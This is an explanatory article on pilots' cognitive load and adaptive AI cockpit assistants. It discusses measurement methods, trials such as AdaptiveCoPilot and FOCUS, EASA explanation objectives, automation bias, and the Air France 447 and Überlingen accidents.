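Cognitive load is different from stress, fatigue and situation awareness. Stress is a response to threat or pressure, and a pilot who works out a fuel plan on a quiet flight may be under load without feeling stressed. Fatigue is a reduced ability to perform, after poor sleep or long work for example, and it makes the same task more demanding. Situation awareness is an understanding of what is happening and what will happen next. A calm, rested pilot with little to do can still lack it, for example by being wrong about whether the flaps are set.

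A shorter message may help an overloaded pilot, but a tired pilot needs rest, and a pilot who has misunderstood the situation may need more information.

The body's signals don't distinguish well between high workload, fatigue and startle. Chowdhury, Vhaduri and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Multimodal Pilot Stress and Fatigue During Flight Sessions*, recorded student pilots during flight training. Skin conductance, which rises with sweating, increased steadily across flights, as did skin temperature. The students also reported more exhaustion after flying. In the startle trial by Duchevet and colleagues, skin conductance also rose after a simulated lightning strike. A system that measured only skin conductance therefore couldn't tell which of the three conditions had caused a rise.

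Some researchers therefore try to estimate situation awareness directly. For *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025), a team in Colorado had 31 people manage four subtasks in an aircraft simulation. The team tested what participants knew about the situation and recorded their physiological signals with six sensors, in order to train a model to predict awareness from those signals.

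### Seconds saved and seconds added

An assistant can take over searching for reports, calculating fuel and remembering the results, but the pilot then has to monitor the assistant, check its output, talk to it and recover from its interruptions. The table shows an invented example in which a pilot compares three airports for a diversion.

| Work | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
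| Find weather and runway reports | 60 seconds | – |
| Calculate remaining fuel | 30 seconds | – |
| Read the assistant's table | – | 15 seconds |
| Check its entries against the original reports | – | 45 seconds |
| Ask what the fuel figure includes and hear the answer | – | 25 seconds |
| Pick up the task that the assistant interrupted | – | 15 seconds |
| Compare the airports and choose | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
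| Total | 110 seconds | 120 seconds |

The assistant saves 90 seconds of searching and calculation but adds 100 seconds of other work. Most of the added time comes from details missing from its table. If the table gave the age of each report and stated that the fuel figure included the final reserve, the pilot might need only 15 seconds to check it and wouldn't have to ask, which would reduce the added work to 65 seconds. Skipping the question and all the checks would reduce it to 50 seconds, but any error in the table would carry over into the decision.

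Time is only a rough guide to load. Thirty seconds of mental arithmetic may demand more effort from a pilot than 45 seconds of comparing numbers on a screen. When the work occurs also matters. Ten extra seconds make little difference in cruise, but a five-second question during an approach can make a pilot miss a change in speed. In Zhang's study, pilots decided faster after the engine failure when they had assistance, so assistance can save time overall, but those timings didn't measure how hard they were working.

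### How researchers measure load

Nobody can observe cognitive load directly, so researchers infer it from ratings, performance or signals from the body. The delays below are approximate.

| Measure | What it detects | Delay | What else can produce the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX (Task Load Index) | A person's own ratings of a task's demands | Minutes, because people usually rate the task afterwards | Faulty memory, or a wish to appear capable |
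| Secondary task | Capacity left over for an extra task, such as responding to tones | Seconds to minutes, to collect enough responses | The pilot decides to ignore the extra task |
| Eye tracking: gaze | Where the pilot looks and for how long | Under a second | A badly calibrated tracker, or a stare without attention |
| Eye tracking: pupil size | Widening of the pupil with mental effort | About a second | Dim light or strong emotion |
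| Heart rate and its variability | Arousal of the body | Seconds for rate, often a minute or more for variability | Fear, physical effort, caffeine or a change in breathing |
| EEG (electroencephalography) | Electrical activity of the brain, through electrodes on the scalp | Milliseconds for the signal, seconds or minutes for a stable estimate | Blinks, muscle activity or drowsiness |
| fNIRS (functional near-infrared spectroscopy) | Changes in blood oxygen near the surface of the brain, by shining light through the scalp | Several seconds, plus any averaging | Head movement, breathing or blood flow in the scalp |

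The NASA-TLX has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time demand, performance, effort and frustration. Averaging them into one score can hide the source of the load. A pilot doing a hard calculation and a pilot using a frustrating touchscreen could get the same score.

Performance on a secondary task shows how much mental capacity the main task leaves, but doing the secondary task uses some of that capacity. This is acceptable in a simulator but hard to justify in flight. Researchers can instead use a task the pilot already does, such as answering radio calls, though there may be too few calls to give a timely estimate.

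The relation between brain activity and load is also nonlinear. *AdaptiveCoPilot* cites earlier fNIRS research in which activity increased with the load on working memory until the load exceeded the person's capacity, and then weakened. A moderate reading could therefore come from a pilot who is coping well or from one who can no longer keep up. Measuring the pilot's performance as well would help to distinguish the two.

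### From signal to changed assistance

An adaptive system uses one or more of these measures to change what it does during a task. For van Weelden, Prinsen and colleagues (2025), in *Prototyping and Evaluating a Real-time Neuro-Adaptive Virtual Reality Flight Training System*, what changed was the difficulty of a training exercise, but the loop has the same steps as in an adaptive cockpit assistant:

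1. Thirty-two electrodes record the pilot's EEG during a 120-second exercise in virtual reality.
2. Software filters out interference and calculates the strength of different brain rhythms.
3. A trained model labels the load in the whole exercise as low or high.
4. After a "high" label, the next exercise is one level easier. After a "low" label, it is one level harder.
5. The pilot flies the next exercise, which produces new signals.

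Van Weelden and colleagues had fifteen Dutch air force pilots with little flying experience each fly two series, one that adapted to their workload and one that became steadily harder. The five difficulty levels ranged from clear weather to fog with a false horizon. Workload ratings, engagement and flying performance did not differ significantly between the series. None of the pilots noticed that the adaptive series was responding to their workload. Ten preferred it, but only after the researchers had explained it.

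The model may have misclassified these pilots' load. It was 78 per cent accurate in tests on data from six earlier pilots, but their high load came from a listening task, whereas in the new experiment it came from poor visibility. The model may have learned to recognise listening, or doing two things at once, rather than load in general. Brain signals also differ between people, and the model was not calibrated for each pilot. Its labels followed no clear pattern, and for five of the 15 pilots they never changed, however hard the exercise was. Under the rules, a pilot always labelled "low" would go from level 3 to level 5 and stay there, while one always labelled "high" would end up in clear weather.

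Even 78 per cent accuracy would be low for a cockpit. A system that labelled every two-minute stretch of a two-hour flight would get about 13 of its 60 labels wrong. Van Weelden and colleagues suggest a short calibration for each pilot and recommend that a person check the system's decisions during development.

### AdaptiveCoPilot

*AdaptiveCoPilot* changes the guidance instead of the task. Its developers, from several universities and the defence company Northrop Grumman, built it for the preflight checklist of a UH-60 Black Hawk helicopter in virtual reality. They first interviewed a retired fighter pilot, a flight instructor and an aviation researcher, who all wanted a flexible safety assistant that didn't give rigid commands. The developers then wrote 28 rules for adapting the guidance, based on the experts' advice and theories of workload.

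An fNIRS sensor on the forehead takes ten readings a second, and the software analyses them in ten-second windows. Separate models then label the pilot's working memory, attention and perception as underloaded, optimal or overloaded. PHI-3, a small language model from Microsoft, receives these labels with the current checklist step and the direction of the pilot's gaze. Its instructions contain the rules, material from the helicopter's manual and some worked examples. The model then chooses how to present the next step and how much to include:

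- If the pilot is overloaded, it mainly uses a "ghost hand" that points to the right control, with no more than a short spoken instruction.
- If the load is optimal, it combines the hand with speech and adds some context.
- If the pilot is underloaded, it adds text and more detail to hold the pilot's attention.

Eight licensed pilots took part in the main experiment. Five flew light aircraft for recreation, two were fighter pilots and instructors, and one flew Black Hawks. Each completed nine procedures under three conditions, in varying order. In the baseline condition they had a paper checklist and an alert for errors. In the random condition they also received guidance in a randomly chosen form with fixed content. In the adaptive condition PHI-3 chose the form and adjusted the content. Guidance appeared ten seconds after the last correct action if the pilot hadn't correctly started the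 next one.

The random condition is a good control, because it separates the effect of adapting the guidance from the effect of having any. The results were mixed:

| Outcome | Adaptive compared with baseline | Adaptive compared with random |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of an optimal working-memory label | About 2 times as high | About 4 times as high |
| Odds of an optimal attention label | No significant difference | No significant difference |
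| Odds of an optimal perception label | About 4 times as high | About a third lower |
| Errors | About 55% more (p = 0.02) | No significant difference |
| Completion time | No significant difference (p = 0.30) | No significant difference (p = 0.40) |

The analysis doesn't support the abstract's claim of shorter completion times. The increase in errors is more worrying. Random and adaptive guidance led to similar numbers of errors, which suggests the problem was the guidance itself rather than how it adapted. The developers think pilots became complacent and concentrated less than they did with paper alone. If so, an "optimal" working-memory label may partly mean that pilots had stopped working out the steps themselves.

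The working-memory result is also less certain than it looks. The models update ten times a second using a ten-second window, so consecutive estimates share almost all of their data, and the thousands of readings from at most eight pilots are far from independent. Some fNIRS data from two pilots were unusable. The language model also confused attention problems with perception problems and had trouble choosing suitable guidance for them, which may explain why adaptation didn't help with either.

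Five more pilots tried the system and joined the interviews, making 13 in all. Most liked it. One said it gave the next step at the right moment without irrelevant details, but another complained that after an error it didn't show which step to return to. The two Black Hawk experts said experienced crews wouldn't need it in normal operations and recommended it for trainees. One pilot said the extra background in the random version could help a complete beginner, but still expected the adaptive version to support novices better without overwhelming them. The groups were too small to show whether novices and experts benefit from different guidance. All the tasks took place before take-off, so the trial also can't show how the system would affect a pilot who is flying at the same time.

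### An assistant for a startled pilot

The HAIKU project's startle assistant, FOCUS, is designed to help a single pilot after a sudden event. One function helps the pilot calm down. Green light on the screens and in the cockpit brightens and dims over ten seconds to pace the pilot's breathing, and a wristband vibrates 60 times a minute to imitate a slow heartbeat. The other directs the pilot's attention. It follows the pilot's gaze with an eye tracker and gives each flight parameter a score that drops while the pilot isn't looking at it, depending on how important the parameter is and how fast it is changing. If the score gets too low, a coloured box appears around the instrument until the pilot looks at it.

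Duchevet and colleagues tested the prototype with five professional pilots flying alone in an A320 simulator. A simulated lightning strike disconnected the automation during the final approach. Three of the pilots also flew a take-off in which the cargo shifted and pitched the nose up. The prototype couldn't yet detect startle, so the experimenters activated it themselves.

The boxes were more useful than the calming aids. One pilot had missed a change in speed until the assistant drew attention to it, and another said that the boxes saved time. But pilots found it hard to think about their breathing while dealing with failed automation. Nobody noticed the wristband during the scenarios or used the display of their own heart rate once the emergency began. Overall, the pilots were unsure whether the assistant reduced the effects of startle, and the trial can't show whether it did because there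 was no comparison flight without it.

A gaze score also doesn't measure understanding. Someone can look straight at the airspeed without taking it in, particularly when startled, and the box would still disappear. The breathing light could distort estimates of load based on heart rate variability, because slow, regular breathing increases that variability. The system might then show a lower load even though the emergency had not become easier.

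CORDIS lists the startle assistant among HAIKU's less mature prototypes, and research on the missing detector continues. *Distinguishing Startle from Surprise Events Based on Physiological Signals* (2025), whose authors include members of the FOCUS team, reports that machine learning can reliably tell the two reactions apart. A detector in service would also have to avoid false alarms during hours of ordinary flight.

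### What a false reading does

In the FOCUS trial, the eye tracker several times failed to register that pilots were looking at the heading or at their alignment with the runway, so red boxes stayed around instruments they were already watching. With several boxes on the screen, some pilots didn't know where to look first. The system was meant to guide their attention, but it added to their cognitive load.

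A false reading of overload may be harder to notice when it causes the system to remove information. Suppose an assistant shows "Divert to B: runway at A wet 50 minutes ago". The pilot turns to look for a newer report, and the head movement disturbs the sensor. The system classifies this as overload and shortens the message to "Divert to B". This removes the age of the report while the pilot still needs it. It also leaves only a command, the form that did the most harm in Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment when the information was wrong.

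An fNIRS system can detect overload correctly but too late to help. Blood oxygen takes several seconds to respond to brain activity, and a ten-second window then mixes the new signal with older data. The system might therefore need 10 to 15 seconds to recognise a sudden overload, which is too slow for a collision warning and at least half of the roughly 20 seconds for which startle disrupts thinking. It might then simplify the display after the pilot has finished the urgent actions and wants the details.

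The loop can also oscillate. For example, on a load scale from 0 to 100, the flight itself might put the pilot at 60 and a detailed display might add 20. If the assistant shortens the display above 70 and restores it below 70, the pilot's load goes from 80 to 60 and back to 80 each time the estimate updates. If the assistant takes over tasks instead of shortening the display, the pilot might give up the radio and get it back a few seconds later, with a handover each time.

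Engineers usually set two thresholds to keep the display from switching back and forth. The assistant might shorten the display when the workload reading rises above 75 and restore it only when the reading falls below 50, so a shortened display would stay short at 60. However, details then return late when the work eases. It is safer still if the assistant stops volunteering details but keeps them available and shows that it has done so, because the pilot can then retrieve them after a false reading.

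An assistant can also adapt without measuring the pilot's mental or physical state. The aircraft's systems already register the altitude, the phase of flight and many failures, so a rule could, for example, keep messages short below 10,000 feet. Such a rule can't adjust for an unusually tired pilot, but it avoids the error of treating a head movement as a sign of overload.

### How long an explanation should be, and when to give it

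In Issue 02, EASA's guidance for systems at Level 1B and above includes objectives EXP-13 to EXP-16, which address the mental effort that explanations require. In EXP-13, EASA asks the manufacturer to define how much detail explanations should give, considering the task, the situation, and the user's expertise and general trust in the system. A detailed explanation may be easier to understand fully but takes more effort to process, while one that is too short may leave the pilot unsure what to do.

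At 150 words a minute, a pilot spends 24 seconds listening to a 60-word explanation. In that time, an airliner in cruise covers about three miles. A shorter version, "B is longer. A was wet 50 minutes ago," takes less than four seconds. It omits the stopping distance and how the assistant weighed the options, but includes the age of the report that A was wet.

EASA expects experienced users to need less detail than novices, and users who trust the system to accept less detail. This is probably right, but designing an assistant to give less detail to pilots who trust it more is risky, because those who trust it too much would see the fewest reasons to doubt it.

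EXP-14 covers customisation. The designer can set the amount of detail, the pilot can choose it beforehand, or the system can adapt it to the context within limits fixed in the design. A setting that suits a pilot in cruise may be far too wordy in an emergency. Separate settings could also make things harder for two-pilot crews. If the captain sees only the recommendation and the first officer sees the age of the report, they have to notice the difference before they can discuss the airport properly.

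Under EXP-15, the manufacturer decides when explanations are available. EASA wants training to teach pilots how the system reasons, so that they can interpret much of its behaviour without an explanation in flight. The system should inform the crew before it takes an action that affects the flight, partly to avoid startling them. It can explain its longer-term strategy while it carries out the action. EASA sees no benefit in a real-time explanation when time is critical, and the pilot can get it afterwards.

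Under EXP-16, pilots should be able to request an explanation or more detail. This lets an assistant keep its first message short, but the pilot has to know that the message leaves something out and have time to ask. The first message should therefore include any warning about old or missing data, and the assistant can provide the full calculation on request.

Duchevet and colleagues reached a similar view of training from their startle trial. Startled pilots have little capacity to follow an assistant's reasoning, so pilots may have to learn how it works through training and by reviewing its output after flights. But the team warns against building trust in training and then relying on the assistant alone when something goes wrong.

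### Who sees the pilot's data

A system that estimates a pilot's cognitive load also produces a record of how the pilot coped. In *Building Trustworthy Cognitive Monitoring for Safety-Critical Human Tasks*, Grzeszczuk, Pochwatko and colleagues (2025) note that operators may fear that employers will use such monitoring to evaluate and remove them. They propose introducing it gradually and openly, as support for the operator. They add that monitoring can also benefit staff, because maps of where people look can reveal a badly arranged workstation.

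The fear is reasonable because the signals are ambiguous. An airline that saw repeated "overload" labels might conclude that a pilot was unfit, when the cause was a poorly fitting sensor or a model that didn't suit that person. Pilots who expected this might refuse to wear the sensors, or switch the system off on the difficult flights it was designed for.

Deleting the data after each flight would protect pilots but would conflict with another EASA objective, EXP-09, which calls for recordings that let investigators reconstruct the sequence of inputs to and outputs from the AI after an accident. An adaptive assistant's inputs include the pilot's heart rate or brain signals. EASA also wants recorded data to support routine safety monitoring, including by the organisations that use the system, which could make the data more accessible to the pilot's employer. A manufacturer could store only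 the labels "low" and "high" and discard the signals behind them. Investigators would then know that the assistant had shortened its message because it registered an overload, but they couldn't check whether the pilot had been overloaded.

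## What happens when the advice is wrong

If investigators know what an assistant displayed before an accident, they can tell whether the crew followed bad advice or the assistant never warned them of the problem. Automation makes both errors more likely, but each needs a different remedy.

### Commission, omission and underreliance

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, defines a commission error as following an automated instruction without checking it, or despite information that contradicts it. In an omission error, a person fails to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. A crew makes a commission error if the assistant lists a runway as dry and the crew lands on it even though the tower has just reported standing water. It makes an omission error if it misses a fuel leak because the assistant shows no warning and nobody looks at the fuel gauges. Both errors fall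 under automation bias, which means using automated cues instead of seeking out information.

*Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned*, a review for the US transport department, describes an accident that comes close to an omission error. In 1985 one engine of a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power over the Pacific. The autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust, which hid how far out of balance the aircraft was. The crew concentrated on the engine, and the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the captain recovered it.

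The table shows how these errors relate to overreliance and underreliance.

| | Advice is right | Advice is wrong | Assistant is silent about a real problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot goes along with the assistant | Appropriate reliance | Commission error (overreliance) | Omission error (overreliance) |
| Pilot reaches a different conclusion | Underreliance | Correction | Pilot catches the problem |

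Accepting correct advice once (the top left cell) doesn't prove that the pilot's trust was justified, because a pilot who accepts all advice would do the same. Trust is justified if the pilot has grounds for it, such as the assistant's good record in similar conditions or a quick check of the source. An experiment has to include bad advice to distinguish pilots who have such grounds from pilots who accept everything.

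Advice can also be wrong when the system has not failed. EASA treats error management and failure management separately in Issue 02. For example, an assistant that lacks traffic data may recommend an airport that is already full. The assistant is working as designed, so a self-test would find no fault.

### What pilots did with a false engine warning

The best-known experiments on automation bias in pilots date from the 1990s. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, simulated an emergency in which crews had to decide whether to shut down an engine. They compared a paper checklist with two electronic ones, and also compared crews who did the steps from memory with crews who read them. They concluded that more automatic procedures, including steps done from memory, discourage crews from gathering information. Crews may then rely on the aircraft's state shown on the checklist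 instead of checking the system itself.

According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), 75 per cent of crews with an electronic checklist shut down an engine, compared with 25 per cent of those with a paper one. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, describes the engine as the wrong one. The difference is large, but the groups could have been as small as four crews each, with three shutdowns in one group and one in the other.

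*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) describes an experiment with 25 airline pilots who were used to highly automated cockpits. Each pilot flew a simplified simulator alone. At several points the automation failed without an alert, for instance by not carrying out a change correctly. The pilots could have noticed these failures on their displays, but they missed about 55 per cent of them. The simulator also displayed a false engine-fire message while the other engine indications remained normal.

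Pilots who shut the engine down later justified this by describing several other signs of fire. Mosier (2009) explains in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* that none of those signs had been present. She calls this phantom memory and suggests that experience can make it worse, because experienced pilots know what a fire should look like. Phantom memory also makes a pilot's sincere account of cross-checking the advice weak evidence that they did so.

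In later research that Mosier describes, pilots who faced contradictory indications took longer and checked more. Under time pressure they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses. Pilots are therefore most likely to miss an assistant's bad recommendation when they are in a hurry.

### An aid that helped overall

An experiment in Skitka's report measured both the benefits and the harm of an automated aid. Eighty students tracked a target with a joystick, watched gauges and followed their position on a map. Half had the aid, which told them when and how to respond to events. Out of 100 events, the aid was right about 88, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their instruments were always accurate.

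The table gives the average number of correct responses. Some entries were calculated by subtraction from the reported figures, and the last row shows what a person would have scored by always following the aid.

| | Aid right (88 events) | Aid silent (6) | Aid wrong (6) | Total (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students with the aid | 83.0 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 88.7 |
| Students without it | 71.9 | 5.8 | About 6 | 83.7 |
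| Aid obeyed exactly | 88 | 0 | 0 | 88 |

The aid improved students' overall performance, though they did far worse on the 12 events where it was wrong. Their checking added little to the aid's own accuracy. They corrected an average of 5.6 of its 12 errors but made errors on five of the 88 events it got right, a net gain of less than one event in 100.

The students thought the aid gave a correct instruction 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent, yet they still followed about two thirds of its wrong instructions. Telling people to trust an assistant less may therefore do little to make them check it.

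### When a pilot makes the advice better or worse

The same accounting works for a pilot and an assistant. Suppose, as an invented example, that the advice is right 95 per cent of the time. The pilot rejects 2 per cent of the right advice and corrects 30 per cent of the wrong advice. The share of right decisions is

0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.931 + 0.015 = 0.946

In 1,000 decisions, the pilot corrects 15 of the assistant's 50 mistakes but wrongly overrides 19 of its 950 good recommendations. The team is therefore right 94.6 per cent of the time, slightly less than the assistant alone, at 95 per cent. If the pilot corrects 40 of the 50 mistakes (80 per cent) and still wrongly overrides 19 good recommendations, the team is right 97.1 per cent of the time.

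More generally, let *p* be the share of advice that is right, *f* the share of right advice that the pilot rejects, and *c* the share of wrong advice that the pilot corrects. The team beats the assistant when

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c > p

which simplifies to

c > f × p / (1 − p)

At *p* = 0.95, *p*/(1 − *p*) is 19, so a pilot improves on the assistant only if their correction rate is more than 19 times their rate of false rejections. A pilot who rejects 2 per cent of good advice has to correct more than 38 per cent of bad advice. A pilot who rejects more than about 5.3 per cent of good advice cannot improve on the assistant even by correcting every mistake.

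The more accurate an assistant is, the harder it is for a pilot to improve on its score by rejecting some of its advice. An assistant that is 99 per cent accurate gives 99 pieces of good advice for every bad one, so a pilot who rejects 2 per cent of the good advice will lower the score even if they catch every error.

The calculation makes several assumptions:

- Every decision is either right or wrong.
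- A pilot who rejects right advice always ends up with a wrong decision.
- A correction means finding the right answer, which is more than noticing that the advice is bad.
- The three rates stay the same across easy and hard cases.
- All wrong decisions do equal harm.

The last assumption matters most in a cockpit. A pilot who rejects the best airport usually has an acceptable second choice, but following bad advice onto a runway that is too short may cause a crash. If following wrong advice does *k* times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the threshold is divided by *k*. With *k* = 10 and 2 per cent false rejections, the pilot needs to correct only 3.8 per cent of the bad advice to reduce the expected harm. A pilot who corrects 30 per cent makes the team considerably safer, even though its accuracy falls.

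### What larger bodies of research add

Poor teamwork of this kind is common outside aviation. Zhang and colleagues note that people and AI together often perform worse than one of them alone, and attribute this to overreliance and underreliance. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks. Combining people and AI tended to improve performance when people alone were better than the AI alone, and to reduce it when the AI was better.

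In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues pooled 18 experiments on automation. More automation improved routine performance but made people worse at coping when it failed. The harm was greatest once the automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. That step resembles the boundary between human augmentation (1A) and human assistance (1B), which suggests that designers should expect more trouble from a ranked list of options than from a display of facts. The results from Sarter and Schroeder's icing displays and Zhang's diversion assistant suggest the same.

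Recent experiments with pilots provide less direct evidence. Guidance increased errors in the AdaptiveCoPilot trial, but the trial did not include deliberately wrong guidance, so it can't show how often pilots would have caught wrong guidance.

Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors*, studied an imperfect aid in a simulated drone collision-avoidance task. Earlier research had found that false alarms mainly make people slower to act on the next alarm, whereas misses mainly make them monitor the situation themselves while the aid is silent. They examined whether people react this way because false alarms are more noticeable or because they change trust. The answer matters for setting the warning threshold, since lowering it to prevent misses could teach pilots to ignore warnings.

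### How far the older results transfer

The 1990s experiments probably exaggerate some problems. The students in the laboratory weren't responsible for anyone's life, and aids that failed on 12 events in 100 would not pass certification today. Airlines have used electronic checklists for decades. Boorman (2001), in *Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists*, argues that they reduce or eliminate several errors that crews make with paper, such as skipping a line. Boorman worked for Boeing, which sells aircraft with such checklists. His argument doesn't contradict the 1992 result, because a checklist can help crews complete a procedure correctly while making them less likely to notice that it is the wrong procedure.

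An experiment on a new assistant should compare it with the tools that crews already use, and paper checklists are no longer the obvious choice either. In *A Novel Automated Electronic Checklist for Non-Normal Event Resolution Tasks*, Linskens, Reitsma and colleagues (2021) had 12 commercial pilots compare a more automated checklist with a reproduction of the one in the Boeing 787.

In other respects the old results may be too optimistic. Skitka's students had instruments that were always correct, and a pilot with a false fire warning could check the engine temperature. When an assistant recommends Hanover over Berlin, no gauge shows which airport is better. Mosier argues that pilots in automated cockpits mainly check whether their indications are consistent with each other. A recommendation based on the same data as the display will be consistent with it even when both are wrong. Unlike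 the checklists of 1992, a language model can also give persuasive reasons for its recommendation.

The 55 and 75 per cent figures therefore probably cannot be applied to present-day assistants. But the experiments do show that professional pilots can miss contradictory information in plain view, which is enough reason to test new assistants with deliberately wrong advice.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. According to the July 2012 final report by the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot flying raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning that its wings no longer produced enough lift. The crew had to lower the nose to recover.

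The aircraft also had a flight director, which displays bars showing pilots how to pitch and roll to reach a target. The bars disappeared when the speed data became inconsistent, then returned several times. When they returned, the target could be the current rate of climb, so a pilot following the bars would keep climbing. The procedure for unreliable airspeed was to switch the flight directors off, but this crew left them on.

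The BEA could not establish how closely the pilot followed the bars. It concluded that the bars may have led the crew to believe their actions were appropriate, and listed this among several possible reasons the crew did not recognise the stall. If the pilot did follow the bars, he made a commission error.

The stall warning, meanwhile, was correct and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The crew did not respond appropriately, so in this respect the problem was underreliance. The warning then stopped because the measured speed was so low that the computers treated the data as invalid. Later, the crew lowered the nose, which was useful, but this made the data valid again and the warning returned. A pilot could therefore have wrongly taken silence as a sign of safety.

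The flight director and the stall warning used conventional software and no machine learning, so the accident provides no evidence of how often a learned model would fail, or of whether pilots would follow a spoken recommendation as they might have followed the bars. But an AI assistant could create the same danger if its advice returned after bad data and looked exactly as it did before. The BEA recommended reviewing whether a crew should have to re-engage the flight director after it disappears. It also wanted the bars to disappear or show suitable commands during a stall warning. Similarly, a diversion assistant that has lost its weather data could wait for the crew to restore its ranking.

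### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 and a DHL Boeing 757 collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people. The German accident investigation bureau (BFU) published its report in May 2004. Both aircraft were at flight level 360, and the controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late.

The main events happened in less than a minute:

1. The controller told the Tupolev to descend, 43 seconds before the collision.
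2. Seven seconds later, the collision avoidance system TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.
3. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew kept descending, though one of its members pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb.
4. The controller, who did not know about the TCAS commands, repeated his instruction to descend.
5. The aircraft collided, both while descending.

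The Tupolev's crew relied too much on the controller, whose instruction was wrong for that moment, and too little on TCAS, which was right. The BFU found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so it did not treat the crew's decision as a simple failure of judgement. The Tupolev's operations manual described obeying air traffic control as one of the most important protections against collision, and TCAS as an additional aid.

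TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote, so the accident is not evidence about the accuracy of learned models, but a crew using an AI assistant could also get conflicting instructions. The assistant might recommend diverting to one airport while the airline's dispatcher recommends another. Someone has to decide in advance which source prevails, or at least ensure that each receives the other's advice. A crew planning a diversion normally has time to call the dispatcher and ask, which the Tupolev's crew did not have.

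### Why collision advice is mandatory and diversion advice should not be

European rules now require pilots to follow a TCAS command immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. Pilots may depart from the command only if following it would endanger the aircraft, and they must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

This last prohibition follows from arithmetic. An aircraft that climbs at 1,500 feet per minute for 20 seconds gains 500 feet. If the other aircraft descends at the same rate, the two gain 1,000 feet of separation. If both descend, as at Überlingen, they gain none. A pilot who disobeys therefore also takes away the protection of the people in the other aircraft.

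Pilots have complied much less than the rule requires. In a 2007 review, James Kuchar and Ann Drumm of MIT Lincoln Laboratory described radar recordings of pilots' responses around Boston. Only 13 per cent responded as quickly and strongly as TCAS's designers assumed. Another 63 per cent manoeuvred in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and 24 per cent went the opposite way. Some of those pilots may have had the other aircraft safely in view, so these figures don't translate directly into collisions. The data are old and come from one region, but they show that pilots don't always respond to a command as the designers expected.

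As a rough illustration, if the 24 per cent were all rejections of right advice, then by the earlier condition, letting pilots use their discretion would be better than having them always obey only if TCAS were wrong in more than 19 per cent of cases. Even then, pilots would have to correct every one of its mistakes within seconds. Since 2009, Airbus has gone further by offering a mode in which the autopilot flies the TCAS manoeuvre. Pilots can still disconnect the autopilot, but they no longer have to fly the manoeuvre by hand.

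The balance is different in a diversion. The crew can call an airport, ask about space and compare the answer with the assistant's data, so it has a real chance of correcting bad advice. Rejecting good advice also does less harm, as long as the alternative is safe. The assistant may also lack decisive information. A rule requiring pilots to follow Zhang's diversion assistant would have sent every crew to Hanover, including those that knew the airport was filling up.

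A sensible rule could still require pilots to respond to some advice. For example, the crew might have to acknowledge a warning that the runway is too short before continuing. This would address underreliance while leaving the decision to the crew. If too many warnings required acknowledgement, pilots would probably start acknowledging them by reflex, so the rule should apply only to the most serious ones.

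### Manual and decision skills

Correcting bad advice requires skills that pilots may not use when they rely on an assistant. An NLR report on manual control in highly automated airliners describes how hard it is to move from monitoring very reliable systems to making decisions and taking full control of the aircraft. Pilots could lose two skills, flying by hand and working out what to do.

In a 2014 experiment, Stephen Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft and scan instruments mostly well, even when they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map, deciding on the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse on these tasks. Inside Science's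 *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014) summarises the concern as a loss of the critical thinking that pilots need in unexpected situations.

A larger experiment is less reassuring about manual flying. In 2016, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann tested 126 airline pilots on an approach without the usual automation. Recent practice predicted the pilots' precision better than total flying experience did. Both results can be right, because a hand-flown approach can be adequate but less precise than it used to be.

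The usual remedy for declining manual flying skills is practice. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. Haslbeck and Hoermann's results support this, though their study compared pilots who already had different amounts of practice and did not assign practice at random.

To maintain decision skills, airlines could require crews to plan some diversions in the simulator without the assistant, or to name their own choice before seeing its ranking. Casner's results make this plausible, since the pilots who stayed mentally engaged did better. But that finding is a correlation, and no trial has shown how much practice pilots would need to keep their ability to catch an assistant's mistakes.

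The most direct warning about AI comes from medicine. A 2025 study followed Polish endoscopists whose clinics had introduced an AI that marks possible growths. When these doctors worked without the AI, the share of examinations in which they found at least one precancerous growth was 22.4 per cent, down from 28.4 per cent before its introduction. Because the study compared periods before and after the introduction, other changes could explain part of the fall. The doctors had performed thousands of examinations, so experience alone may not protect a skill.

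### When both members use the same bad data

The team-accuracy calculation assumes that all wrong recommendations are equally easy to correct, which is false if the pilot and the assistant rely on the same source. Suppose the pilot corrects 80 per cent of mistakes in the assistant's reasoning, but none that come from data they both use. If 60 per cent of the wrong advice comes from shared data, the pilot corrects only 0.4 × 80 = 32 per cent of it. If the pilot also rejects 2 per cent of correct advice, the team is right 94.7 per cent of the time, which is again less often than the assistant alone.

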